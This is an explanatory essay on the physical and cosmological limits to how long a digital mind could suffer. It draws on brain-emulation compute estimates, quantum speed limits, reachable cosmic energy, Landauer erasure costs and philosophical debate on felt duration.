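# Physical and cosmological limits on how long a digital mind could suffer

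## If death did not end a mind's suffering, what would?

A person's suffering ends at death, if not before, so a life of 80 years limits it to about 2.5 billion seconds. A digital mind, meaning a subject of experience that runs as a computation on hardware, would have no natural lifespan. Its memories and present state would be data. Whoever held the data could copy it, repair it from a backup, move it to a new machine when the old one wore out, or use it to restart the mind years after a power cut. If a restored copy carries on the same mind, destroying the machine would not end that mind while a copy survived elsewhere.

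Such a mind could stop because its controller (the person, institution or AI system that decides whether it keeps running) switched it off permanently, or because the world ran out of something the computation needs. Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any in history. People who write about them sometimes imagine a controller who never switches the mind off, and describe suffering that goes on indefinitely or even infinitely. Whether physics and cosmology allow suffering to last that long depends on how fast a mind can run, how much energy anyone can collect for it, how long hardware lasts, and what the universe does in the very long run.

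### What "indefinite" can mean

The word "indefinite" covers three different claims. The weakest is that nobody has scheduled an end to the suffering. A prisoner without a release date serves an indefinite term in this sense, but could still be released tomorrow. This claim is about the controller's plans and doesn't depend on physics.

"Indefinite suffering" may instead mean suffering that is finite but vastly longer than recorded history, such as a billion years or 10^50 years.

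The strongest claim is that the suffering is endless, which could refer to external or subjective time. External time is what clocks outside the mind measure. Subjective time is the time the mind lives through, and it grows with the number of its mental steps. The speed-up is the ratio of subjective to external time, so at a speed-up of 1,000 the mind lives through a thousand years in one external year. A mind short of power could run at a speed-up below one. If s(t) is the speed-up at external time t, the mind's total subjective time is the integral of s(t) over the whole period in which it runs. Endless suffering requires that this total be infinite and that there be no last moment.

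Running forever is different from experiencing an infinite amount of time. Suppose a mind runs at human speed for a year, at half speed for the next year, at a quarter for the year after, and so on. It never stops running, yet its subjective time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never reaches two years. Now suppose a mind lives through one year in the first six months, another in the next three, and so on, with each subjective year taking half as long as the one before. It would live through infinitely many years by the end of one external year. These examples don't establish that any hardware could run this way, but they show that the universe's lifespan alone doesn't determine whether a mind could suffer forever in subjective time.

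Measuring a life in mental steps assumes that pausing a computation adds no subjective time. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a computation paused for 1,000 years midway through an experience: does the experience stretch over the millennium, or does the subject feel nothing in the gap? Anyone who thinks that physical timing is part of what makes an experience would want a measure other than counting steps.

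### One sufferer or many

A second ambiguity is between how long one mind suffers and how much suffering there is in total. If a million minds each suffer for 80 years, the total is 80 million years of suffering, though none of them suffers for longer than a human lifetime. A single mind that suffers for 80 million years produces the same total, but it suffers a million times as long as each of the others.

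Physical limits affect how long one mind can suffer differently from how many minds can suffer. A fixed store of energy allows a certain number of computational steps, which the controller can use for one mind or divide among many. But prolonging one mind's suffering requires steps that run in sequence, so adding machines in parallel helps only up to a point. The machine or its successors must also survive the whole time. Spreading across many galaxies increases the number of minds far more easily than it extends the life of any one of them.

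Total suffering is also hard to measure because it is unclear how to count digital minds. Campero and colleagues recount a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gradually slides an insulator into all the wires of a computer until there are two computers running the same program. If experience depends on computation alone, there should now be two identical experiences where there was one, although the program has not changed. It is unclear when the second experience began. The answer affects the total amount of suffering but not how long it lasts from the inside, which is what the contrast with human death concerns.

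### What has to be assumed

Any estimate of how long a digital mind could suffer rests on three assumptions. The first is that digital minds can have experiences, including unpleasant ones. The second is that experience depends on computation, so more steps of the right kind mean more subjective time. The third is that whoever controls the mind never relents.

The best-known argument for the first two comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, until the brain is all silicon and the person behaves as before. If the experience at the end were very different, say blue where it had been red, it would have changed over some stretch of the series. Surgeons could then switch back and forth across that stretch, and the person's experience would flip between red and blue while the person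 noticed nothing and kept reporting red. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the experience would stay the same. If so, a faithful silicon copy of a brain in agony would be in agony too. The philosopher Rosa Cao replies that even the first replacement may be impossible. Real neurons constantly remodel themselves and respond to many chemical influences in ways that depend on their history, so a chip that did exactly the same job might have to be very like a neuron.

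Many others doubt one or both assumptions. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes computational functionalism, the view that the right computations produce consciousness, as the dominant framework of recent decades. It says a rival is gaining ground, biological naturalism, which holds that only the right kind of biological system is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness is tied to how a living body regulates itself, and the physicist Roger Penrose holds that human insight exceeds what any algorithm can do. *Consciousness* (2014), by Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, applies integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. Under that theory, a computer simulation of a conscious brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated star does not bend space around the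 computer. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation is a description that an experiencing observer must impose on a physical process, so running a program could imitate experience but never produce it. Campero and colleagues, who sort 14 such objections, point out that the two assumptions can fail separately. Someone could believe that minds are analogue computations and deny that any digital machine has one, or believe that experience needs more than computation and allow that some digital hardware supplies the rest.

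If the first assumption is false, a digital mind cannot suffer at all. If only the second is false, we can no longer convert energy into steps and steps into subjective time. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, reports a proposal by Milinkovic and Aru that consciousness may need a biological style of computation, in which a system's energy use is bound up with what it computes. They allow that a non-biological system could have this property. But a machine slowed and cooled to save energy seems a poor candidate, and such machines would last the longest.

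The third assumption, that the controller never relents, is a stipulation. Real controllers die, lose wars, change their minds or go bankrupt. Assuming one who never relents removes every limit except the physical ones, so the result is an upper limit, not a forecast. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts from digital minds research, AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will create one at some point. The respondents reached no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds will be good or bad on balance, though they leaned slightly towards good. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. None of these figures is the probability that somebody will torment a digital mind for as long as physics permits,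 and calculations about stars or black holes can't provide it either.

### Energy, entropy and heat death

A computer needs power, and the physical limits on very long computations depend mostly on where that power comes from. In everyday physics, energy does not disappear, so a computer turns electrical energy into an equal amount of heat. But it uses up free energy, which is energy that can still do work because things are not yet in equilibrium. For example, a hot cup of coffee in a cool room could drive a tiny engine until the coffee and the room reached the same temperature. All the energy would still be there, but it could no longer drive an engine.

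The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the principle that limits how much work heat can do in the 1820s. In modern terms, heat Q at temperature T_hot, in surroundings at T_cold, can do at most Q × (1 − T_cold/T_hot) of work, with temperatures in kelvin, which count up from absolute zero. A thousand joules of heat at 600 kelvin can do at most 500 joules of work in surroundings at 300 kelvin, and none in surroundings at 600 kelvin.

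Entropy measures how far this levelling has gone. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is S = k ln Ω, where Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside and k is a constant of nature. There are far more ways for heat to spread through the room than to stay in the cup, so coffee cools and does not reheat itself. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of any isolated system does not fall, except through chance fluctuations that are extremely rare for anything large.

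Computer memory is made of bits, each with two possible states. Resetting a bit to zero, whatever it held before, reduces those two possible states to one, and the entropy it loses passes into the surroundings as heat. A mind that keeps overwriting its memory therefore keeps using up free energy. The minimum energy needed for each reset, called the Landauer limit, is lower in colder surroundings.

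As the universe expands, the radiation left over from its early period cools, and it is now at 2.7 kelvin. In colder surroundings, a computer can erase each bit of information with less energy. But the expansion also carries other clusters of galaxies out of reach, and it is speeding up because of what cosmologists call dark energy. Meanwhile, the stars are using up their fuel. If all this continues, the universe will approach heat death, the state in which no free energy is left and so nothing can compute. Despite the name, it would be extremely cold. Lord Kelvin and Hermann von Helmholtz developed the idea in the 1850s. By the 1870s, the German philosopher Philipp Mainländer had found consolation in the thought that it would end suffering.

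### Does heat death settle the matter?

The same consolation appears in arguments about AI. Johnston (2022) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, *Which possible AI impacts should receive the most additional attention?* A commenter named Question Mark proposed s-risks, because the scope of the suffering "could be infinite". Guy Raveh answered that it is "surely not infinite", because heat death and the finite number of atoms in the universe set a limit. Question Mark replied that nobody can rule out travel to other universes, and pointed to a chart by the futurist Alexey Turchin of ways our descendants might survive heat death. Another commenter, Frank_R, noted that most or all such ideas involve speculative physics. Raveh also objected, without relying on cosmology, that it seems implausible for an AI to keep people alive in order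 to torture them.

One of Raveh's two physical reasons, the number of atoms within reach, limits how many minds can run at once and how much each can remember, but not how long they run. A clock with only twelve numerals can likewise keep striking for as long as someone winds it. An argument from information has the same gap. Pain needs some physical record in the sufferer, and a finite region with finite energy holds finitely many bits, so there is a greatest possible pain. That may be true, but it limits only how much a mind can suffer at a given moment, not how long the suffering can last.

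The case for an eventual end to the suffering therefore rests on heat death. It requires that the universe does run down, which depends on how the expansion behaves in the far future, and that a mind could take only a finite number of steps beforehand. The universe may draw ever closer to equilibrium without reaching it on any particular date, and a mind that slowed down as its surroundings cooled might get more steps from each unit of free energy than from the last. Its total could then converge, like the halving series above, or grow without limit. Anyone who says the suffering would surely end also has to address the exits Question Mark had in mind, such as passage to another universe, although being unable to rule out such a passage is a very weak reason to expect one.

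Even if the argument succeeds at every point, it rules out only endless suffering. A black hole with the mass of a galaxy takes something like 10^100 years to evaporate, and some free energy remains until then. A controller with that much time could make a mind suffer for more than 10^90 times the length of human history before stopping.

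## How much subjective time can fit into a second?

A controller with 10^100 external years available could inflict far more than 10^100 subjective years of suffering by running the mind on a fast computer. At a speed-up of a million, the mind would live through a year in about 32 seconds. At a speed-up of a billion, it would live through an 80-year human lifetime in 2.5 seconds, and the present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, in just under 14 years.

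The maximum speed-up depends on how much computation a mind needs for each subjective second and how fast a machine can physically perform that computation.

### How much computation a human-like mind needs

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain differ by nearly thirty powers of ten, mainly because people disagree about how much of the brain's detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out the range in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and simulating its parts in software. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts a simulation would have to track by the arithmetic operations per part at each time step and by the number of time steps per second.

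| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their electrical spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of each small piece of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Chemicals involved in metabolism | 10^25 |
| Proteins as well | 10^26 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The entry of 10^22, for example, comes from multiplying 10^15 pieces of neuron by 1,000 operations for each piece and 10,000 time steps per second. The arithmetic is rough, since the factors listed for individual neurons multiply to 10^19 but the roadmap gives 10^18.

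The roadmap also lists many estimates that other people had reached by different methods. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10^16. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much computing would match the retina's image processing, scaled it up to the whole brain and got about 10^14. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle started from the energy that nerve signals use and got 2 × 10^15. The physicist Jack Tuszynski got 10^28 because he assumed that the brain also computes with microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, whose units switch every nanosecond.

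Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, whether or not the machine copied the brain's parts. After consulting more than 30 experts, he found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second would be enough. He based that range on estimates of what it takes to model the brain's signalling mechanisms, and gave less weight to scaling up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or visual cortex.

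Carlsmith also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, which at the Landauer limit is enough for roughly 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%.

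AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* instead estimates how often signals pass along the brain's connections. It then assumes that brains have the same ratio of calculation to communication as computers, which gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS.

The estimates cluster between 10^13 and 10^18 operations per second if only the spikes and connections of neurons matter, and rise steeply if the chemistry inside cells matters too. Carlsmith's figures are for matching the brain's performance, which a machine could do without copying whatever makes pain hurt. Copying that too might take 10^22 operations per second or more, or fewer than 10^15 if pain depends on only a small part of the brain.

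Neuroscience can't yet settle which details of a brain an experience depends on. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of conditions, although the worm has only 302 neurons and biologists had mapped their connections by 1986. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report substantial advances since the 2008 roadmap in recording brain activity, mapping brains and emulating them, but researchers can't tell from a better map which details matter for experience.

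From here on, we assume that a human-like mind needs 10^15 operations per subjective second. This figure is a convention near the middle of the lower estimates. If the true figure is 10^18, the same number of operations produces a thousandth as much subjective time.

### How fast can matter compute?

A computer has to change its state to compute, and quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. The smallest useful change is to a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the original. An older result tied the minimum time for such a change to the spread in the system's energy, meaning how far its energy is from having one definite value. But a system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread, so this result didn't limit how fast a computer with a given average energy could run.

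Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a limit that depends only on average energy. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to reach a distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A system flipping back and forth between two states can therefore take at most 2E/πħ steps per second. One that runs through a long series of different states can take half as many, about 3 × 10^33 per second for each joule. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, explain that some systems can reach the two-state limit exactly, so it can't be lowered in general.

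The energy in this formula is the energy the machine contains, not the energy it uses up. In principle, a machine could keep computing with the same joule.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the limit to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The laptop uses all the energy in its mass for computing. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. If one mind could use them all, it would live through about 5 × 10^35 subjective seconds in every external second, more than 10^18 times the present age of the universe. This figure is too high, because Lloyd counts flips of single bits, while the brain estimates count arithmetic operations that each take many flips.

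Such a machine would be nearly impossible to control. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion produced an error, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's total power output. Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes with the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second, which is still 10^25 times what one human-like mind needs.

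### Why signal delay limits a single mind first

These totals count the operations in every part of the machine, and a single mind could use very few of them. Lloyd shows that dividing the same energy among more logic gates leaves the total unchanged, because each gate runs proportionately slower. That suits a controller running many minds side by side, but a single mind's steps have to follow one another. If a thought draws on a memory, a sound and a pain in the foot, signals from different parts of the machine must meet before it can occur, and no signal travels faster than light.

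Light crosses a machine one centimetre wide in 0.01 m ÷ (3 × 10^8 m/s), or about 3 × 10^-11 seconds. A signal travelling 10 centimetres through a brain takes about 3 milliseconds along a nerve fibre that conducts at 30 metres per second, and about 30 milliseconds along one that conducts at 3 metres per second. Dividing these times by the light-crossing time gives a speed-up of 10^8 to 10^9. The speed-up would be closer to 10^7 for a mind that depended only on the brain's fastest fibres, which conduct at about 150 metres per second.

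The other limits are much looser. A cubic centimetre of ordinary matter weighs a few grams, so by Lloyd's estimate it could perform around 10^37 operations per second, enough for a speed-up of 10^22. Each bit could flip about 10^15 times per second, while the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times per second, which would allow a speed-up of 10^12. Signal delay would remain the tightest of these limits even if a mind needed 10^27 operations per subjective second.

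Signal delay depends on size, so a smaller machine could be faster. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap puts the memory needed for a brain's neurons and connections at 8,000 terabytes. At one bit per atom, that would fit into a speck about 0.2 millimetres wide, which light would cross in about a fiftieth of the time it takes to cross a centimetre. But heat would be a serious obstacle. At a speed-up of 10^9, a mind performs 10^24 operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, even a perfectly efficient machine would give off about 3 kilowatts, which is a lot for a one-centimetre cube. The speck, running fifty times faster, would have to shed more than 100 kilowatts through a far smaller surface. A machine that avoided erasing bits could run cooler. So 10^9 is a reasonable round figure for a fast, compact machine, though no law of physics forbids a somewhat higher speed.

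Making the machine bigger slows the mind down, because signals take longer to cross it. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, so a single mind spread through a computer that size would think no faster than a person if its parts had to communicate as a brain's do.

A black hole is the one machine Lloyd considers that would avoid the problem of signal delay. If a kilogram of matter were compressed into a black hole, a signal would take about as long to travel around it as a bit takes to flip. But the black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, and physicists don't know whether anyone could program one, even in principle.

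Any finite maximum speed also rules out the mind that lives through infinitely many years within one external year, because its speed-up would have to grow without limit. By Margolus and Levitin's result, its computer's energy would also have to grow without limit. With limited energy, a mind can live through only a finite amount of subjective time in any finite external time, so endless suffering would require a machine that runs forever.

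### Does a faster mind suffer for longer?

These calculations assume that a mind running 1,000 times faster suffers 1,000 times as much per external second. At this speed, the mind experiences about 17 minutes in each external second. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky give the example of an emulated person who, at this speed, watches through a camera as somebody drops a mug and could finish the newspaper before the mug lands.

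Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish this speedup from misjudging how much time has passed. A stimulant may make someone's thoughts race without much changing the speed of the brain's basic operations, whereas a faster computer speeds up all of an emulation's operations at once. If a judge sentenced this emulated person to four years in prison, that could mean four external years, which would be 4,000 subjective years, or four subjective years, which would be over in about a day and a half. They state the principle that subjective duration is what counts wherever the duration of an experience matters morally, but they don't argue for it.

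In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen accepts that pain is worse the longer it lasts, but denies that it is worse merely because it feels longer. He first sets aside mistaken beliefs about how long a pain lasted, since someone who was in pain for six minutes and is convinced it was five still had six minutes of pain. If felt duration matters, it has to be something in the experience itself, and Mogensen considers two accounts of what that could be.

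On one account, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled a few seconds as about five minutes. Mogensen finds this plausible as an explanation of the feeling, but he sees no reason why pain should be worse just because the thoughts accompanying it are faster. Racing thoughts could make pain more intense, for example through panic, but that would be a difference in intensity rather than subjective duration.

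The other account holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. Pied flycatchers can see a light flickering up to 146 times per second, against about 60 for humans, which might mean that they experience more frames per second. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and that counting frames gives absurd results for it. If its whole uninterrupted experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second of it.

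He can see how extra frames might make pain worse if each frame were a brief burst of experience followed by an unconscious gap. Packing the bursts closer together would fill more of each second with pain. But this could increase the pain by a factor of at most 1 + y/x, where x is the length of a burst and y the length of a gap. If bursts filled a tenth of ordinary waking life, closer packing could make the pain at most ten times worse. A factor of a billion would require people to be conscious for only a billionth of the time they think they are. Besides, on this explanation, the pain would be worse because it took up more clock time.

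Mogensen describes a different case that many people find more convincing. Probes record every detail of a woman's neural activity throughout her life. After the woman, Simone, dies, computers replay the recording at different speeds. One replay takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but the computations are identical and no copy could tell which replay she was in. It seems that each copy must suffer equally.

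Mogensen replies that "could not tell" depends on an unstated assumption about which moments to compare. If we compare the copies at the same clock time after each replay begins, their experiences differ greatly. If we match them by subjective time, we have already assumed that subjective time is what counts. And if any pairing of moments will do, we can pair each moment t of an unchanging one-second pain with moment 2t of an unchanging two-second pain, which makes the two indistinguishable even though the longer one is clearly worse.

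That example is less damaging to a view that counts computation. If the two pains occur in minds running at the same speed, the two-second pain involves twice as much computation, so this view also counts the longer pain as worse. Mogensen also replies to the argument from identical computations. He says that abstract models of computation leave out how long each step takes, which he regards as a known shortcoming when they are applied to real minds. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, *Welfare and felt duration*, avoids abstract models by imagining two identical brains in which the same physical events occur, but twice as fast in one of them.

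Another commenter, replying to Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, points out that lowering a processor's clock speed doesn't slow its signals, but only lengthens the wait between steps. If experience stops during the wait, the extra time seems no more important than time spent unconscious. This is a good objection for digital minds, but it depends on that assumption. In the same summary, Mogensen describes his view as unstable. He puts the probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 10 to 30%, while the researcher Jason Schukraft puts it at 70%.

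Counting operations is also an unreliable way to measure subjective time, because the count depends on how the simulation is written. Halving the time step doubles the number of operations, but the simulated person still lives through the same day. The speed-up therefore has to be the rate at which brain processes run in the simulation divided by their rate in a living brain. The figure of 10^15 only converts that speed-up into the computing power needed.

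Whether suffering is measured in subjective or external time can reverse which of two minds suffers longer. Suppose one mind runs at a billion times human speed for one external year, and another runs at a billionth of human speed for a billion external years. In subjective time, the fast mind suffers for a billion years and the slow one for a single year, while in external time the figures are swapped. If unconscious gaps explain the difference, the fast mind suffers for somewhat more than a year, but far less than a billion.

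The slow mind needs only about 3 × 10^22 operations for its entire run, the same as a mind that runs at human speed for one year. If suffering is measured by external duration, a controller could prolong it enormously by slowing the mind down, with no extra computation, and the main limit would be how long the hardware lasted rather than how much energy was available. If the mind feels nothing between steps, slowing it down would not prolong its suffering.

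The calculations below use subjective time, as does physicist Freeman Dyson's formula for how much a mind could experience in a cooling universe. If Mogensen is right, these totals overstate how much fast minds suffer and may understate how much very slow ones do.

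## How much energy can be reached, and how much thinking would it buy?

If each mental step takes the same amount of energy, a mind that runs a billion times faster uses up its supply a billion times sooner. The total subjective time a controller can inflict therefore depends on how much energy the controller can collect and how little each step can use. The universe may contain infinitely many galaxies, but if its expansion keeps speeding up, only a finite number of them can ever be reached.

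### Why the reachable universe is finite

Clusters of galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is growing. Under a cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, the distances between them will eventually double about every 12 billion years. A light signal that leaves the Earth today can travel forever, but it will make less and less progress across a map of where the galaxies are now. If distances were already doubling at that rate, the signal would cross 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. Its total would approach 17.3 billion light years but never reach it.

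The expansion has not quite settled into steady doubling. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the true limit for a signal leaving today, called the event horizon, at 16.5 billion light years. Nothing we do now can ever affect a galaxy beyond it, and we will never see what is happening there now. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already past it, and we see them only by light they gave off long ago.

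The horizon exists because the expansion is accelerating. *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons* explains that a universe that expands forever has an event horizon if and only if it has a positive cosmological constant. Without a horizon, light could eventually reach any galaxy, and a controller might keep finding new fuel forever. The claim that energy is finite therefore depends on the standard account of dark energy being correct.

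Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies can still be reached and that roughly three move out of reach every year. A controller who waited ten million years would lose only about 0.2% of them, while one who waited a billion years would lose about 20%. After about 150 billion years, nobody here could reach anything outside the Local Group, the Milky Way and the 54 galaxies that gravity binds to it. Travel speed matters more than an early start. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could go only a tenth as far as light, and so could reach only about a thousandth as much matter.

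A controller could set up separate groups of minds in all these galaxies, each group using local fuel. Powering a single machine from so many places is harder, because the energy has to come back. Even light can go out and return only within half the horizon distance. A sphere of that radius has one eighth of the reachable volume, so it contains about 2.5 billion galaxies.

### How much energy could a controller bring to one place?

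Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated the most energy that anyone could collect at one point. They imagine a shell of self-copying machines that expands in all directions at nearly the speed of light. Wherever the shell meets matter, the machines convert all of its mass into radiation and beam it home. They might convert the matter by squeezing it into tiny black holes, which would evaporate almost instantly. Sending the matter itself would be worse, because the expansion of space reduces a slow object's kinetic energy faster than it reduces the energy of radiation.

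To keep the mathematics simple, Krauss and Starkman treat the expansion as already exactly exponential. The horizon is then at a distance of c/H, where c is the speed of light and H is the expansion rate, or about 14 billion light years. Suppose some matter is now at a fraction x of that distance. By the time the machines reach it, cosmic distances have grown by a factor of 1/(1 − x), and by the time its radiation gets home, they have grown by 1/(1 − 2x). Radiation loses energy in proportion to the stretching of space during its journey, which cosmologists call redshift. The fraction of the energy that arrives is therefore

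(1 − 2x) / (1 − x).

If energy is radiated from a quarter of the horizon distance, two thirds of it arrives. The fraction falls to a third at four tenths of the horizon distance, and it is zero at half the horizon distance or more.

Collecting matter out to only half the distance to the horizon yields one eighth of the matter inside it, and Krauss and Starkman estimate that redshift reduces the energy of that matter by another factor of eight. So 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon could reach the centre. They calculate this as about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. That is the energy in the mass of 2 × 10^20 Suns.

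Their redshift factor looks too severe. Averaging the fraction above over the whole sphere gives about 0.36 instead of 1/8, which would nearly triple the total. Krauss and Starkman also estimate that allowing for the real expansion history would roughly double it. These corrections matter less than the calculation's optimistic assumptions of near-light-speed travel and complete conversion of all matter to energy. Most of that matter is dark matter, and physicists don't know what it is.

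Ordinary ways of getting energy from matter release much less. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) lists the share of a fuel's mass-energy that various processes could provide. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases less than a billionth, and fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7%. Letting matter spiral into a black hole releases 6% to 32%, depending on the black hole's spin.

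*Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper 2018) considers a more modest project, in which a civilization moves whole stars into the Local Group before the expansion carries them away. It would surround each star with collectors and use the starlight to propel the star inwards. Heavy stars would burn out on the way, and the lightest would shine too weakly to outrun the expansion, so the best candidates have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Travelling at up to a tenth of the speed of light, the civilization could gather such stars from as far as about 200 million light years away. Thirty billion years from now, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise. Hooper assumes that nearly all the collected light can be converted into motion, but doesn't explain how.

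### What it takes to erase a bit

How many bits a controller could erase with this energy depends on the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, derives it from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 removes all of that entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

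Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Gurses describes a 2012 experiment in which Bérut and colleagues used a microscopic bead in one of two wells as a one-bit memory. As they reset the bead's position more slowly, the heat released came closer to the limit. A typical logic gate in today's chips uses about 6.5 × 10^-16 joules each time it switches, more than 200,000 times the limit.

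Refrigerating the computer doesn't lower the limit, because pumping heat from a cold machine into warmer surroundings takes work. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the energy needed per bit is at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. For a machine that radiates into the present sky, T is 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe, and the minimum is 2.6 × 10^-23 joules per bit.

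### Why empty space never gets completely cold

The temperature of this background radiation halves each time cosmic distances double. If it could keep falling towards absolute zero, the Landauer limit would fall with it, and a fixed store of energy might be enough for any number of erasures. Under a cosmological constant, the event horizon keeps the temperature from falling below a fixed minimum.

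In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking found that the horizon of a black hole should give off faint heat radiation. He and Gary Gibbons then showed that an observer in an accelerating universe should detect similar radiation from the event horizon. Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, and the fluctuations on the two sides of a horizon are correlated. To an observer who has access to only one side, the fluctuations there look like heat. Their temperature is

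T = ħH / 2πk,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. This is the de Sitter temperature, after the astronomer Willem de Sitter, who studied universes of this kind. Today's expansion rate gives about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Gurses uses the slightly slower rate that the expansion will settle into and gets 2.2 × 10^-30. The background radiation will need about 100 halvings to become that cold, which will take over a trillion years.

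Nobody has measured the de Sitter temperature. Vakili cautions that it is an effective temperature that comes from the geometry of spacetime, unlike the temperature of a material heat bath. Using it in Landauer's formula is therefore an extrapolation, though the usual one.

At 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. Dividing Krauss and Starkman's 3.5 × 10^67 joules by this amount gives their limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. They note that if computing power kept doubling every 18 months to two years, as Moore's law describes, its growth would reach this limit within about 600 years. They also consider leaving the computers where the matter is and sending home only the results, so that no energy would be lost to redshift. But each distant computer would have to finish before it lost contact, which gives one at a quarter of the horizon distance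 about 15 billion years. In total, this arrangement would process only about a sixth as many bits.

A looser limit comes from entropy and applies however the energy is collected. Every erasure adds entropy to the surroundings, and the region inside an event horizon can hold only about 3 × 10^122 in units of k. Gurses concludes that a civilization in such a region can perform at most about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations. This limit also covers some possible ways around the energy calculation. For instance, a black hole with nearly the greatest possible spin or electric charge can be colder than the de Sitter temperature, so it would absorb a bit's entropy with less heat. A machine could also erase bits by using up an ordered supply of particle spins instead of energy. Both methods still add entropy to the same region. The limit assumes that dark energy is constant and that the second law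 applies to horizons.

### Does it pay to wait?

If erasing bits takes much less energy in the far future, a patient controller might save fuel until then. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used this idea to suggest that perhaps we see no aliens because advanced civilizations have already gathered what they need and are aestivating (sleeping through a hot season). Since the final temperature is about 10^30 times lower than today's, a joule could eventually power about 10^30 times as many erasures. The mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computation than burning the observable universe could now.

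A working computer can't quite reach the final temperature, because its own waste heat keeps it warmer. The temperature of a machine that radiates into a very cold sky is proportional to the fourth root of its power. If it uses its fuel 10,000 times more slowly, it runs ten times colder and gets ten times as many erasures from the same fuel. Sandberg and colleagues work through three cases for a machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of about 160 million light years:

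- If the machine must use all its fuel within 10^33 years, before protons decay, it runs on 5.7 × 10^21 watts, like a dim star, at about 8 millionths of a kelvin. They give the total as 10^80 erasures.
- If it runs at 10^-8 kelvin on 10^10 watts, like a large power plant, the fuel lasts 5.7 × 10^44 years and is enough for 10^93 erasures. They regard this case as more realistic because, at lower temperatures, quantum effects would keep causing errors that further cooling couldn't prevent.
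- If it runs close to 10^-30 kelvin, it gets 10^115 erasures. But it has to wait about 10^17 years after each one for the heat to escape.

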